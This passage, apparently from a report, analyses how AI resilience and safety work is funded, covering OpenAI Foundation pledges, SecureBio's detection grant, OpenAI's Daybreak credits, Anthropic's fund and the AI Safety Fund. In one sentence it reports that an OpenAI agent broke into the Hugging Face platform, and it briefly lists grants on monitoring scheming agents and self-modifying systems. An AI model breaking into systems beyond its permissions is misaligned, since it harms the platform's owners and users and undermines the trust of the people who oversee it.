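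Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put the foundation's stake in OpenAI at roughly $130 billion. A year later, Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the foundation had become the largest US charity, with $167 billion. The $167 billion figure comes from a tax filing and includes the OpenAI stake.

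The foundation needs cash to make grants, so it has to sell some of its shares, borrow against them or get money from the company. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the reorganisation had opened the way to "significant resources", but he did not explain how the foundation turns shares into cash. Its budget also depends on OpenAI's valuation, and if the valuation halved, the foundation would lose about half its wealth.

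### Pledges and awards so far

Two months after pledging $25 billion for health and AI resilience, the foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). In June 2026 Zaremba repeated the figure and said the money would be spent "in the years ahead", but did not specify how much would go to each area.

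In March 2026, Taylor set a nearer target of at least $1 billion within a year. This pledge overlaps with the first, because it includes early spending from the $25 billion. It also covers jobs and community programmes, so resilience might receive only a small part of it. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, described it as a promise to "grant out" $1 billion, but Taylor wrote only that the foundation "expects to invest" the money, which could include contracts and purchases as well as grants.

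The first figure for resilience alone was the $130 million or more in grants that the foundation was finalising in June. The foundation apparently had particular organisations in mind but had not named them, and a grant can still fall through before both sides sign. In August the foundation said it was "well on our way" to the $1 billion, without giving an amount.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Status |
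|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | Pledge |
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community nonprofits | Award |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | All programmes | Pledge, overlaps with the $25 billion |
| April 2026 | $100 million | Life sciences | Award |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Being finalised |
| About August 2026 | $17.2 million | Early warning of outbreaks | Award, apparently part of the $130 million |
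| September 2026 | More than $125 million | Public data for health research | Award |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community nonprofits | Award |

The table contains no payments, and the $7.6 million that the foundation paid out in 2024 came before all of these promises.

### The comparison with fire and electricity

Zaremba argues in his essay that society needs a programme like this, and he compares AI with earlier technologies that changed almost everything people did, such as fire. Fire kept people warm and cooked their food, but it also burned down their cities. Over time they developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes.

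Electricity went through something similar after Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882. Electric shocks killed workers and passers-by, and some cities debated abandoning the technology. Engineers added insulation and circuit breakers, Underwriters Laboratories tested products independently, and the industry adopted the National Electrical Code. Public investment brought power to places private companies had neglected.

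The history of electrical safety supports doing safety work outside the AI model itself. No single invention made electricity safe, and a circuit breaker protects a house even if the power company behaves badly. This history also suggests that the companies selling a technology will not do all the necessary safety work themselves.

Zaremba identifies speed as a critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. He says people took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to electricity, but have only years for AI. He concludes that they must build the protections alongside the technology.

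This difference weakens the comparison more than he acknowledges. People learned much of what they know about safe wiring from fires and electrocutions, and the lessons stayed useful because the next house had much the same wiring. But by the time a standards body has studied an AI failure and agreed on a rule, companies may have replaced the model that failed. Money can shorten the delay by paying for more researchers or for drills before an accident, but a study of how using chatbots at age 13 affects people at age 25 will still take twelve years.

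AI defences also need constant revision, unlike circuit breakers or brick walls, because criminals with AI systems search for ways around them, such as the one hospital that has not updated its software. Fire codes work largely because the law enforces them. A foundation can pay experts to write an AI standard, but it cannot make companies in general follow it.

Zaremba also lists the internet among earlier technologies, but it fits his argument less well. He doesn't describe how society made the internet safe, and cyber defence is still one of his programme's four areas decades after the internet arrived.

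### How the foundation chose four areas

According to Zaremba, the foundation picked areas that combine large, near-term risks with a chance to have an immediate impact. In March, Taylor listed these areas as biosecurity, model safety, and the effects of AI on children and young people. Zaremba's list in June also included cyber defence.

On cyber defence, he says the foundation expects to concentrate on important organisations with less money, because large companies can spend heavily on their own security. He does not name any, but a small water company or a rural hospital would fit. The programme will also prepare for new security problems from artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

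The companies already spend a lot on model safety, too. Zaremba wants to add independent institutions that test models, public infrastructure for checking that people are using them safely, and more alignment research. Work on young people will start with independent studies of how AI affects their learning, development and relationships. He hopes the findings will later guide product design and the decisions of schools and families.

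The biosecurity programme has the clearest rule for choosing between projects. AI might help an attacker design many different germs, and nobody can know in advance which one, so Zaremba prioritises "pathogen-agnostic" defences, which work whatever the germ is. A good mask or an air filter, for example, could help against both smallpox and an engineered flu virus, whereas a smallpox vaccine would do nothing against the flu. Such defences also partly address the problem of speed, since an air filter does not become useless when somebody designs a new virus.

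Broad defences also have drawbacks. The filters in buildings have to run for years in which no attack happens, and a well-matched vaccine may protect people far better against a particular disease. Zaremba's approach allows for both, since his list of useful technologies includes medical countermeasures, many of which work against only one germ or a family of similar ones.

Zaremba's reason for choosing the four areas does not fully explain why others were left out. Forged evidence in court and AI-assisted fraud are also current risks that a grant could help with. Research on children may take years to produce a reliable answer, so it is an odd choice if the criterion is immediate impact. He says the foundation plans to expand to other areas over time.

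### From technical solutions to an ecosystem

The foundation first presented AI resilience as a search for technical solutions, but Zaremba's essay describes it more broadly. He writes that the early OpenAI team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment one part of the problem, and says society will also need independent research, public infrastructure, coordination between companies and new fields of expertise.

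The change is incomplete. On 1 October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation still described the programme on its home page as support for "practical technical solutions". Its recruitment also leans towards engineering.

The OpenAI Foundation wants formal methods to be central to its cyber programme, according to its job advertisement for a *Program Director, Formal Methods*. These are techniques for proving mathematically that software has a certain property, such as never writing data outside the memory set aside for it. Such a proof would rule out a whole class of flaws at once, whereas the entrants in DARPA's competition found and patched flaws one at a time. These proofs have required a lot of expert labour, and the foundation hopes AI can now do much of it, with independent checks on the results.

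A proof covers only the property that somebody thought to specify. It would not stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. The foundation seems aware of such limits, because it wants a director who understands the gap between a successful proof and a system people can use. The work could help the poorly funded hospitals Zaremba mentions, but only if their suppliers adopted verified code, since a rural hospital won't verify its own software.

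The foundation has also advertised for a "founding grantmaker" in model safety. Its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes how it chooses projects in more detail than Zaremba's essay does. Staff investigate possible grants and make recommendations to the board. They should rank opportunities by impact, tractability (how feasible progress is) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). They may also decide that a new organisation is needed, find someone to run it and provide its first funding.

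As with other invited grants, who gets funded depends a lot on whom the staff know. The job advertisement welcomes applicants with existing relationships across AI safety organisations and companies. Such staff would be good at finding promising researchers in those circles but might overlook a nurse or a trade union with a useful idea.

Another team within the programme, AI Resources, will provide grantees with computing power and access to AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says in another advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Resources*, that it wants to find out whether such resources create more value than cash. The answer probably varies by grantee. A large amount of model access would be more useful to a group that wants to check millions of lines of code than to one that interviews teenagers, which mostly needs to pay interviewers.

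### The one resilience grant with a public name and amount

By December 2026, the recipient and amount of one resilience grant were public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, announced around August that its detection division had received $17.2 million from the foundation. That is about three times the maximum combined value of the twenty British systemic AI safety grants.

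SecureBio looks for dangerous germs in wastewater and nasal swabs. An ordinary test checks only for known germs, so an attacker could evade it by designing a new one. SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting particular germs. Software then flags sequences that look new or engineered. Zaremba had said the foundation would prefer pathogen-agnostic defences of this kind.

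According to SecureBio, the system already works but is too slow. It takes fourteen days to turn a sample into a result that someone can act on, and the grant is meant to cut this to three. If infections double every four days, they would grow almost sevenfold in the eleven days saved, so officials who responded to the earlier warning would face a far smaller outbreak.

SecureBio also promised to raise its average output to 80 billion read pairs (fragments of genetic material read from both ends) a week and to extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities. It will test whether the system consistently misses any class of virus, and hire outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit.

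Little of this is research in the usual sense. Most of the extra speed should come from faster transport of samples, automated laboratory work and better use of computers. The laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but had processed far fewer because the supplies are expensive. An academic panel might turn down a proposal to buy more supplies because it contains no new idea. Buying them could still be the best use of the money, because the warning system's main problems are that it is too slow and too small.

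The grant is easier to assess than most resilience projects, because anyone with the records can check whether results arrive in three days. It is harder to establish whether a warning would save lives, because officials would have to believe it and know what to do next, and the grant does not fund their response. SecureBio says that robust protection for a whole country would cost significantly more. It hopes the project will show governments and other funders what they would get for that money.

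The foundation's exact contribution is also uncertain. SecureBio already had support from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, so it might have found some of the money elsewhere. In that case, the grant may mainly have made the work happen sooner, which has some value because the danger is growing.

If this award is part of the $130 million, it accounts for about 13%. Zaremba had said the grants would become public soon. On 23 November 2026, more than five months later, none of the ten latest items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page announced recipients of resilience grants. Some of the other recipients may have signed agreements and started work without publicity, and security projects can have good reasons to keep details private. But a study of teenagers and chatbots would rarely need to be secret, and neither would the names of most organisations that test AI models.

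The foundation's health programme has been more open than its resilience programme. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants and described several of the projects. One recipient, OpenADMET, will create open data and competitions to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. Outsiders can therefore ask OpenADMET how the work is going, but they do not know whom to ask about most of the resilience money.

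### Jobs and community grants

The foundation announced Jobs and Economic Futures, a separate programme on the economy, a week before Zaremba's essay. He says it is separate because of the scale of the economic change.

The boundary has been unstable since then. The job advertisements list "the future of the economy" among the AI Resilience team's subjects. In October, the foundation's home page showed three priority programmes, which did not include jobs. The foundation may have moved that work into AI Resilience, or the advertisements may use the name loosely. A future total for resilience could therefore include or exclude the economic grants.

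The People-First AI Fund is easier to separate from the AI Resilience programme. The foundation started it in 2025 with $50 million, on the advice of a commission on nonprofits. It made 208 awards that December, leaving $9.5 million for a second wave the following year. In 2026 it committed another $50 million and, among other changes to the rules, made certain community foundations and organisations that pass grants on to others eligible, as the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* explains. The 163 winners in October received an average of about $307,000 each, compared with about $195,000 in the first wave.

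Bloomberg Government's examples from the first year include technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and lessons in how to use AI. The second year's fund is for community services, arts and cultural organisations, and local journalism. Recipients might use AI to help people apply for housing or disability benefits, for instance. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any AI product or none.

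Most of this funding is not for research on resilience. The recipients do not have to study a risk or test a protection, and many will use the money to adopt AI or keep their services running. A few may still make their communities more resilient. For example, a trusted local newspaper can correct a false rumour after an attack, and a class on AI may teach someone to doubt a cloned voice on the phone. But the foundation did not select the groups to test these effects, and because the grants are unrestricted, it would be hard to tell which results came from the money.

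The fund totals $100 million over two years, nearly six times the SecureBio grant. Counting both as resilience research would make the programme look much larger and much better documented than it is.

The same applies to a $50 million partnership that the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced in October 2026. It invites cities to propose ways to use advanced AI in public services. Separately from the foundation's work on young people, OpenAI the company announced $5 million for research on teenagers in its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026).

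### A donor whose wealth rises with OpenAI

The main objection to the programme is that the foundation grows richer as OpenAI does, and OpenAI's products contribute to the risks the grants are supposed to reduce. If a grantee found a serious fault in OpenAI's newest model and customers left, the foundation's stake in the company could lose value. A 1% fall in a stake worth $130 billion would cost the foundation $1.3 billion, ten times the value of the resilience grants it was finalising in June.

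Even if everyone acts in good faith, the Foundation's staff might come to prefer uncontroversial subjects, such as air filters, to research that could embarrass OpenAI. Grantees who hope for a second grant might soften a criticism without anyone asking them to.

The two boards also overlap. Taylor chairs both, and in 2026 the foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining OpenAI's boards. Since staff bring their recommendations to the foundation's board, people with a duty to the company may help decide whether to fund independent tests of its models. This conflict is greater in model safety than in biosecurity, where a better warning system does not threaten any company's sales.

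Critics can also point out that the foundation controls OpenAI, so it can do more than fund defences against AI-designed viruses, as an ordinary charity would. It could make the company delay a model that helps people design them. The grants might also weaken the pressure for stricter rules if OpenAI used them as evidence that it was already doing its part. A single detection grant is unlikely to have much of this effect, given the commercial pressure on AI companies to move fast, but a programme worth billions could.

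The foundation replies that it is a separate nonprofit corporation that "operates independently" of the company in pursuit of its charitable mission. It can control OpenAI and still make its own decisions about grants, but the shared directors make it harder for outsiders to tell when it has decided independently.

One safeguard is the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, which oversees safety and security practices throughout OpenAI, including the company. Another is the set of commitments the foundation made in connection with reviews of the reorganisation by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the foundation will have one director who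 follows the company's affairs without helping to run it.

Christiano also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation says that in this role he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusal protects the government's work from his connection to OpenAI, but it doesn't protect the foundation's grants from the company's influence. The committee deals with how OpenAI builds and releases its models, not with who should decide on a grant that might damage the company. For model safety grants, the foundation could leave that decision to directors with no seat on the company's board, or to an outside panel.

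SecureBio is a useful test of a grantee's independence because it also evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's. SecureBio says that the grant may pay only for detection and doesn't limit what any part of the organisation can research or publish. The team that evaluates models has its own leadership and budget. In April 2026, while the grant was still under discussion, this team published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that described serious weaknesses in the model's safeguards. That is better evidence of independence than a contract clause, though it is only one case. The grant lasts a year, so SecureBio will soon have a reason to stay on good terms with the foundation. A longer grant would have reduced that pressure.

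The AI Resources team is another tie between the foundation and OpenAI. One of its staff will manage a partnership with the company to obtain computing power and tokens (the units in which AI companies measure use of their models). If the foundation buys these for grantees, part of the grant budget will go back to OpenAI, which the foundation partly owns. If OpenAI donates them, a group that tests OpenAI's models may come to depend on the company for its tools. The foundation also plans to deal with other suppliers, which would help if grantees can choose between them.

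A complete list of the $130 million in grants would make these concerns easier to judge. The conflict of interest would look manageable if the list included well-funded groups that were free to test OpenAI's own models and publish the results. If almost all the money went to work that could never cause problems for the company, the critics would have a stronger case, even if every grant was worthwhile.

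## Grants and free access from AI companies

OpenAI the company makes grants separately from the foundation that controls it. On 17 August 2026 it announced awards to 14 projects on how economies and societies can adapt to AI. The projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in API credits, which pay for using OpenAI's models through other software. They run for six months, and OpenAI expects to report results in 2027 (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

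### How OpenAI's own paper set the questions

The grants follow from "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper that OpenAI published in April 2026. OpenAI argued that superintelligence, AI that can outperform the smartest humans, would require rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the working day, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Its proposals included a public wealth fund, safety nets that respond faster and quicker expansion of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI also proposed a "Right to AI", under which governments would treat access to AI much like access to electricity and might subsidise it.

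OpenAI's call for applications, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), required applicants to name a proposal in the paper that their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". A researcher could apply to show that the wealth fund was a bad idea. But a researcher with a question that OpenAI had not raised would have had to tie it to one of the company's proposals. AISI, by contrast, had encouraged applicants to add topics to its list.

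The awards clearly reflect the paper's influence. Two winners, the European Centre for International Political Economy and the Brazilian mathematics institute IMPA, will study the "Right to AI". The Abundance Institute will compare ways for US states to expand electricity supply as data centres demand more. OpenAI could sell more if governments subsidised AI or made power easier to get. The Tax Foundation will examine how to raise public revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits. Its findings may be less favourable to OpenAI, since it could conclude that AI companies should pay more.

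OpenAI says that more than 400 people and organisations responded to its call, but it is unclear how many sent a full application. According to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), an email address for feedback on the paper had already received more than 400 responses by 9 June, while the application portal stayed open until 28 June. If about 400 applied, 3.5% of applicants won, roughly half the success rate in AISI's systemic call.

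### The five resilience projects

OpenAI put nine of the projects under economic opportunity and five under resilience:

- The Institute for Security and Technology will work on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. It wants to define observable signs that a system is modifying itself out of control, a common way for AI labs to classify such incidents, and thresholds at which companies and governments should respond.
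- The biosecurity team at the Nuclear Threat Initiative will examine whether countries can legally share sensitive information about AI's biological capabilities and risks, and then design a basic system for doing so.
- The Council on Strategic Risks will train national security professionals in AI safety, partly through contact with AI labs, and publish analysis on how people can keep control of advanced AI.
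- Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will build AI agents that simulate how households respond to government payments. The agents will use profiles drawn from people's financial transactions, with protections for privacy, and the team will compare their predictions with what households did under earlier policies.
- Yonsei University in South Korea will test whether AI can help assess how well the National Assembly does its oversight work, for example how its members use evidence.

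The first three projects clearly concern harms from AI. The other two, from Nanyang and Yonsei, use AI to improve government and do not study a harm that AI causes. The Nanyang project may still be relevant, because a government that can predict how families will spend a payment may handle mass job losses better.

Some of the economic projects are closer to resilience. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute run a joint commission that will describe low, moderate and high levels of disruption to jobs, and link early signs of each to policies that officials could have ready. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance", which would respond to a broad change in an occupation. If AI halved the demand for translators, for example, a translator might qualify without having to prove that AI caused her own dismissal.

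The grantees' independence is harder to assess. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, notes that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. This makes a party-political bias unlikely, though think tanks on the left and the right can be equally reluctant to criticise a donor. OpenAI calls the recipients independent and invites them to challenge its assumptions, but it doesn't say in its call or announcement who chose the winners, whether it may read drafts, or whether grantees can publish without its approval. The contracts may settle these points. The small size of the grants also makes independence easier, since a large think tank can afford to lose $71,000.

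### What a water utility gets from Daybreak

OpenAI's largest offer is an in-kind commitment of $1 billion to protect essential services. Its president, Greg Brockman, announced it on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The commitment will subsidise Daybreak, a service that lets approved organisations use OpenAI's models for cyber defence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit against the company's own products. It is separate from the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation pledged in March.

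A small water utility whose pump software has not been checked for years could use Daybreak to review the code, investigate suspicious activity, confirm and rank weaknesses, and write and test fixes. It may also get training and technical help. OpenAI is starting a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps American public bodies defend themselves against cyberattacks. OpenAI has not disclosed how many organisations will take part at first.

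The utility first has to win approval, because the form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, guarantees applicants neither eligibility nor access.

After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical assistance. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), teams used this support to find and repair flaws while the water kept running. OpenAI does not say how many utilities used it or how many flaws they repaired, so this is much weaker evidence than the flaw counts from DARPA's competition. Daybreak's training may help with the slow adoption that held back DARPA's finalists.

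OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion in credit within about six months, by early March 2027, or about $167 million a month. If 10,000 organisations took part, each would have to use an average of $100,000. Many of them need the help because they have very few security staff, but this shortage will also limit how much credit they can use.

### How much is a credit worth?

A credit can be valued at its list price, its cost to the giver or its worth to the user. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI gives a water utility a credit with a list price of $100,000. The utility's only security engineer, who works part-time, uses $60,000 of it in six months. Running the models costs OpenAI 30 cents per dollar of list price, or $18,000 in total. The utility saves the $25,000 it would have paid a consultant for a similar review, but its engineer spends $10,000 worth of extra time checking the AI's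 findings, so the credit is worth $15,000 to the utility.

| Way of counting | Amount |
|---|---|
| List price of the credit offered | $100,000 |
| List price of the credit used | $60,000 |
| Price of the same use at a 50% discount | $30,000 |
| OpenAI's cost of running the models | $18,000 |
| Consultant's fee saved, minus the engineer's extra time | $15,000 |

The discount in the third row is realistic. A week after the Daybreak announcement, OpenAI offered every verified US government body the standard tier of Daybreak at half the normal commercial price until the end of 2028 (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). A publicly owned water utility might qualify. If it could have bought the service at half price anyway, the list price is twice the value of the gift.

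The figures in the last two rows could be much higher. If OpenAI is short of computing power, it may have to turn away a paying customer to serve the utility, which adds the lost sale to OpenAI's cost. If the review prevents an attack that would have cut off a town's water, it could be worth millions to residents. The utility could also get nothing from the credit, for instance if its software supplier refuses to install the repairs.

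OpenAI has not explained how it values the credits in the $1 billion. It describes the sum in one place as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as subsidised access alone. The difference matters because an hour of an expert's time usually costs the giver much more than an hour of computing. For now, the $1 billion is best treated as a pledge of products at an undisclosed price. Adding it to cash grants would make almost every other programme in this field look very small.

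The policy grants raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A think tank that writes about tax may use little of its credit, whereas the Nanyang team could use a lot because it plans to simulate households with AI agents. Grantees could therefore use far less than the "up to $1 million" in credits on offer.

### Anthropic's move to larger grants

Anthropic started with cash grants of up to $50,000 for research on AI's effects on work and the economy, offered through the Economic Futures Program it launched in June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Grants started at $10,000 and came with $5,000 in Claude credits, according to the programme's page. Recipients had to share findings within six months.

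The programme was for original empirical research, mainly by economists and doctoral students. They could study how quickly new jobs replace lost ones, why better AI might not raise measured productivity, or which retraining and income support would help displaced workers. Anthropic also offered advice on using data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. Researchers could present policy proposals at separate symposia in Washington and London.

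An in-house team at Anthropic planned to make 20 to 50 awards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. That implies a total of between $200,000 and $2.5 million in cash. Anthropic aimed to issue the first awards in August 2025. Its programme page describes what it was willing to fund but lists no recipients and gives no total. Applications are now closed.

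In July 2026 Anthropic replaced this approach with a $200 million research fund. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out five priorities: how employers introduce AI, help for people changing jobs, income support, ways to give workers a share of AI's gains, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and the fund will not directly support anything below $1 million. At those sizes, the fund would pay for 7 to 40 projects.

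Anthropic said it made the change because it thinks large projects will have more impact and because it found many small grants hard to manage. Large grants can fund studies that are too expensive for a $50,000 grant. One suggestion is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands a few retraining programmes to find out whether they would still work if many people lost their jobs at once. Another is to pay people a livable income for a long period and study their health, families and use of time, as well as whether they work.

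Doctoral students can no longer apply on their own because the fund accepts only institutions. A small pilot would need a partner that runs many pilots. Anthropic's questions come partly from its own policy paper, published in June 2026, but it will consider ambitious proposals outside its priorities. It also invites comparisons of different taxes on AI, including taxes on computing, which could cost Anthropic money.

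### The AI Safety Fund and its administrator

AI companies can give up some control by putting their money into a shared fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this in October 2023 with the AI Safety Fund. It has received just over $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs the fund.

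The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, at first ran the AI Safety Fund independently. The first round of grants, in April 2024, went to invited researchers who were developing tests of AI models (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). The second round was competitive. Its biosecurity call offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year, and under its terms critical views of the donors would not disqualify applicants (AI Safety Fund, *Biosecurity AI Research*, 2024).

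Meridian then ran out of money. On 12 May 2025, Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would close, citing a shrinking supply of projects and a poor funding climate for American non-profits. It laid off most of its staff and tried to move its programmes to other organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, which dates the announcement to June, took over the fund.

The AI Safety Fund survived, and in December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Together they received over $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

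| Grantee | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors for AI agents that may be scheming |
| California Institute of Technology | AI that detects proteins imitating biological threats |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated attempts to provoke dangerous biological answers |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities |
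| FutureHouse | Tests for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people, apparently with industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks from agents that use computers |
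| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of agents |

Most of these projects test AI models or agents, so the fund is only partly a systemic safety programme. The Morgan State project is an exception because it studies what happens when people work with AI. The Caltech detector could also help against a biological threat, regardless of which AI model the attacker used.

The fund has produced some usable results. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a SecureBio test of 322 questions on practical virology problems. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it to check whether a model has a dangerous level of knowledge. Nemesys wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but in June 2025 these were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

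The change of administrator weakened the fund's independence, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the main corporate donors, now manages grants for research on those donors' products. There is no evidence that the Forum has rejected a critical project, and several of the 11 winners look for dangers in the companies' models. But the Forum did not say in its December announcement whether the promise about critical views still applies, or whether it or Meridian picked the winners. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the rest of the money will go to narrow projects on urgent obstacles in safety and security.

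### The case for and against company money

Speed is one argument for taking money from companies. OpenAI announced the winners of its policy grants seven weeks after the deadline, while AISI took more than four months over its systemic grants. But the Forum took almost 11 months to name the winners of the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call, which closed in January 2025, though some winners may have started work earlier.

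A stronger argument for company programmes is that they provide access researchers and utilities cannot get elsewhere. An economist cannot find out from public statistics what people ask Claude to do at work, and a water utility cannot build its own cybersecurity model. But companies can provide this access without choosing the research. Anthropic could share its usage data with researchers selected by a university or public body, and OpenAI could let an independent group decide which utilities get credits. OpenAI has already accepted a similar arrangement in giving money to the Alignment Project, whose donors do not choose who receives grants.

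Companies that profit from AI arguably have a duty to help pay for the damage it does. This duty is a good reason for them to contribute, but it does not entitle them to decide how much they owe or which harms count. A compulsory levy could raise the same money without letting them decide either.

In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) calls OpenAI's April paper marketing presented as policy. He points out that it recommends audits and incident reporting, yet OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required both. He allows that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state making the rules. Even so, research on how to report AI incidents is less useful if its funder opposes laws that would make companies report them. Salvaggio wrote four months before the awards, so his criticism covers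 the research questions but not the funded work.

OpenAI also gains publicity. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) that OpenAI announced the Daybreak commitment on the same day as its new model, GPT-6 Astra. At the time, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was under scrutiny because one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A utility that repairs a flaw is safer whatever OpenAI's reasons, but wanting publicity gives a company a reason to announce the largest figure it can defend, which for credits will usually be the list price.

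Dependence may be the most serious problem in the long run. A utility that builds its security checks around Daybreak will have to start paying when the credit runs out, or retrain its staff on another product. Research groups can become dependent too. SecureBio has publicly criticised an OpenAI model, and two of its funders, the AI Safety Fund and the OpenAI Foundation, are connected to OpenAI. A smaller group with no other donors would risk more by publishing such criticism.

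## Independent philanthropy: Coefficient Giving and Humanity AI

Foundations that do not control a leading AI company also fund resilience work, but their priorities differ. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, tries to identify the disasters that could do the most damage and find people who can prevent them. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations, focuses on the workers, students and artists who already live with AI and wants them to have more say over it.

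According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, Coefficient's largest funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple have donated more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, saying it wanted to help more donors find good projects. It directed more than $1 billion that year, the most in its history.

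The couple also have a financial link to AI through Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle so that any large gain would go to charity. They no longer stand to profit personally, but their philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. This conflict of interest is much smaller than the OpenAI Foundation's, since the stake was equal to about a twentieth of the money in Good Ventures.

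### Three tests for a cause

Coefficient compares causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance depends on how many people a problem could harm, how badly, and how likely that harm is. A problem is neglected if others spend little on it, which matters because the first million dollars usually achieves more than the hundredth. A problem is tractable if more money would lead to progress.

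Suppose a donor must choose between a disease that kills 100,000 people a year and an engineered pandemic with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people in the next ten years. The pandemic's expected toll is a million deaths over the decade, or 100,000 a year, so the two problems are equally important by this measure. If governments already spend billions on the disease and very little on the pandemic, the donor should probably choose the pandemic, provided there is useful work to fund.

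The 1% estimate is the weak point, because nobody can measure the chance of an attack that has never happened. If the true figure is 0.1%, the expected toll is 90% lower.

Most of Coefficient's calls on AI safety and resilience concern very large-scale disasters, but these tests can also lead it to fund other work. In June 2026 it offered $10–30 million for work on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026) explains that global health donors had tended to assume the future would be much like the past.

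### From a short form to a grant

Coefficient's own staff do most of the work of sifting applications, whereas AISI relied on outside reviewers and a panel. In Coefficient's AI governance call, applicants first sent an expression of interest, which was meant to take no more than an hour. Coefficient aimed to reply within three weeks. If staff liked the idea, they usually asked for a full proposal, which would take another two to six hours. A grant investigator then questioned the applicant, helped revise the plan and agreed a budget.

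A short application form wastes less of unsuccessful applicants' time. If 300 teams each spent two 40-hour weeks on a full proposal, they would spend 24,000 hours in total, compared with 300 hours for a one-hour form. But a short form gives reviewers little information about an applicant they don't know, so reputation may count for more. Coefficient Giving's first-stage criteria were the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and theory of change (an account of how the project would reduce the danger). Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance also warned that familiarity with the funder's general outlook would probably improve an applicant's chances, though Coefficient expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

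Coefficient did not set a number of winners for that call. It intended to fund, or recommend to other donors, any proposal that met its general standard. Outsiders could not see how high that standard was, and most rejected applicants would not receive any feedback.

### The 2026 biosecurity call

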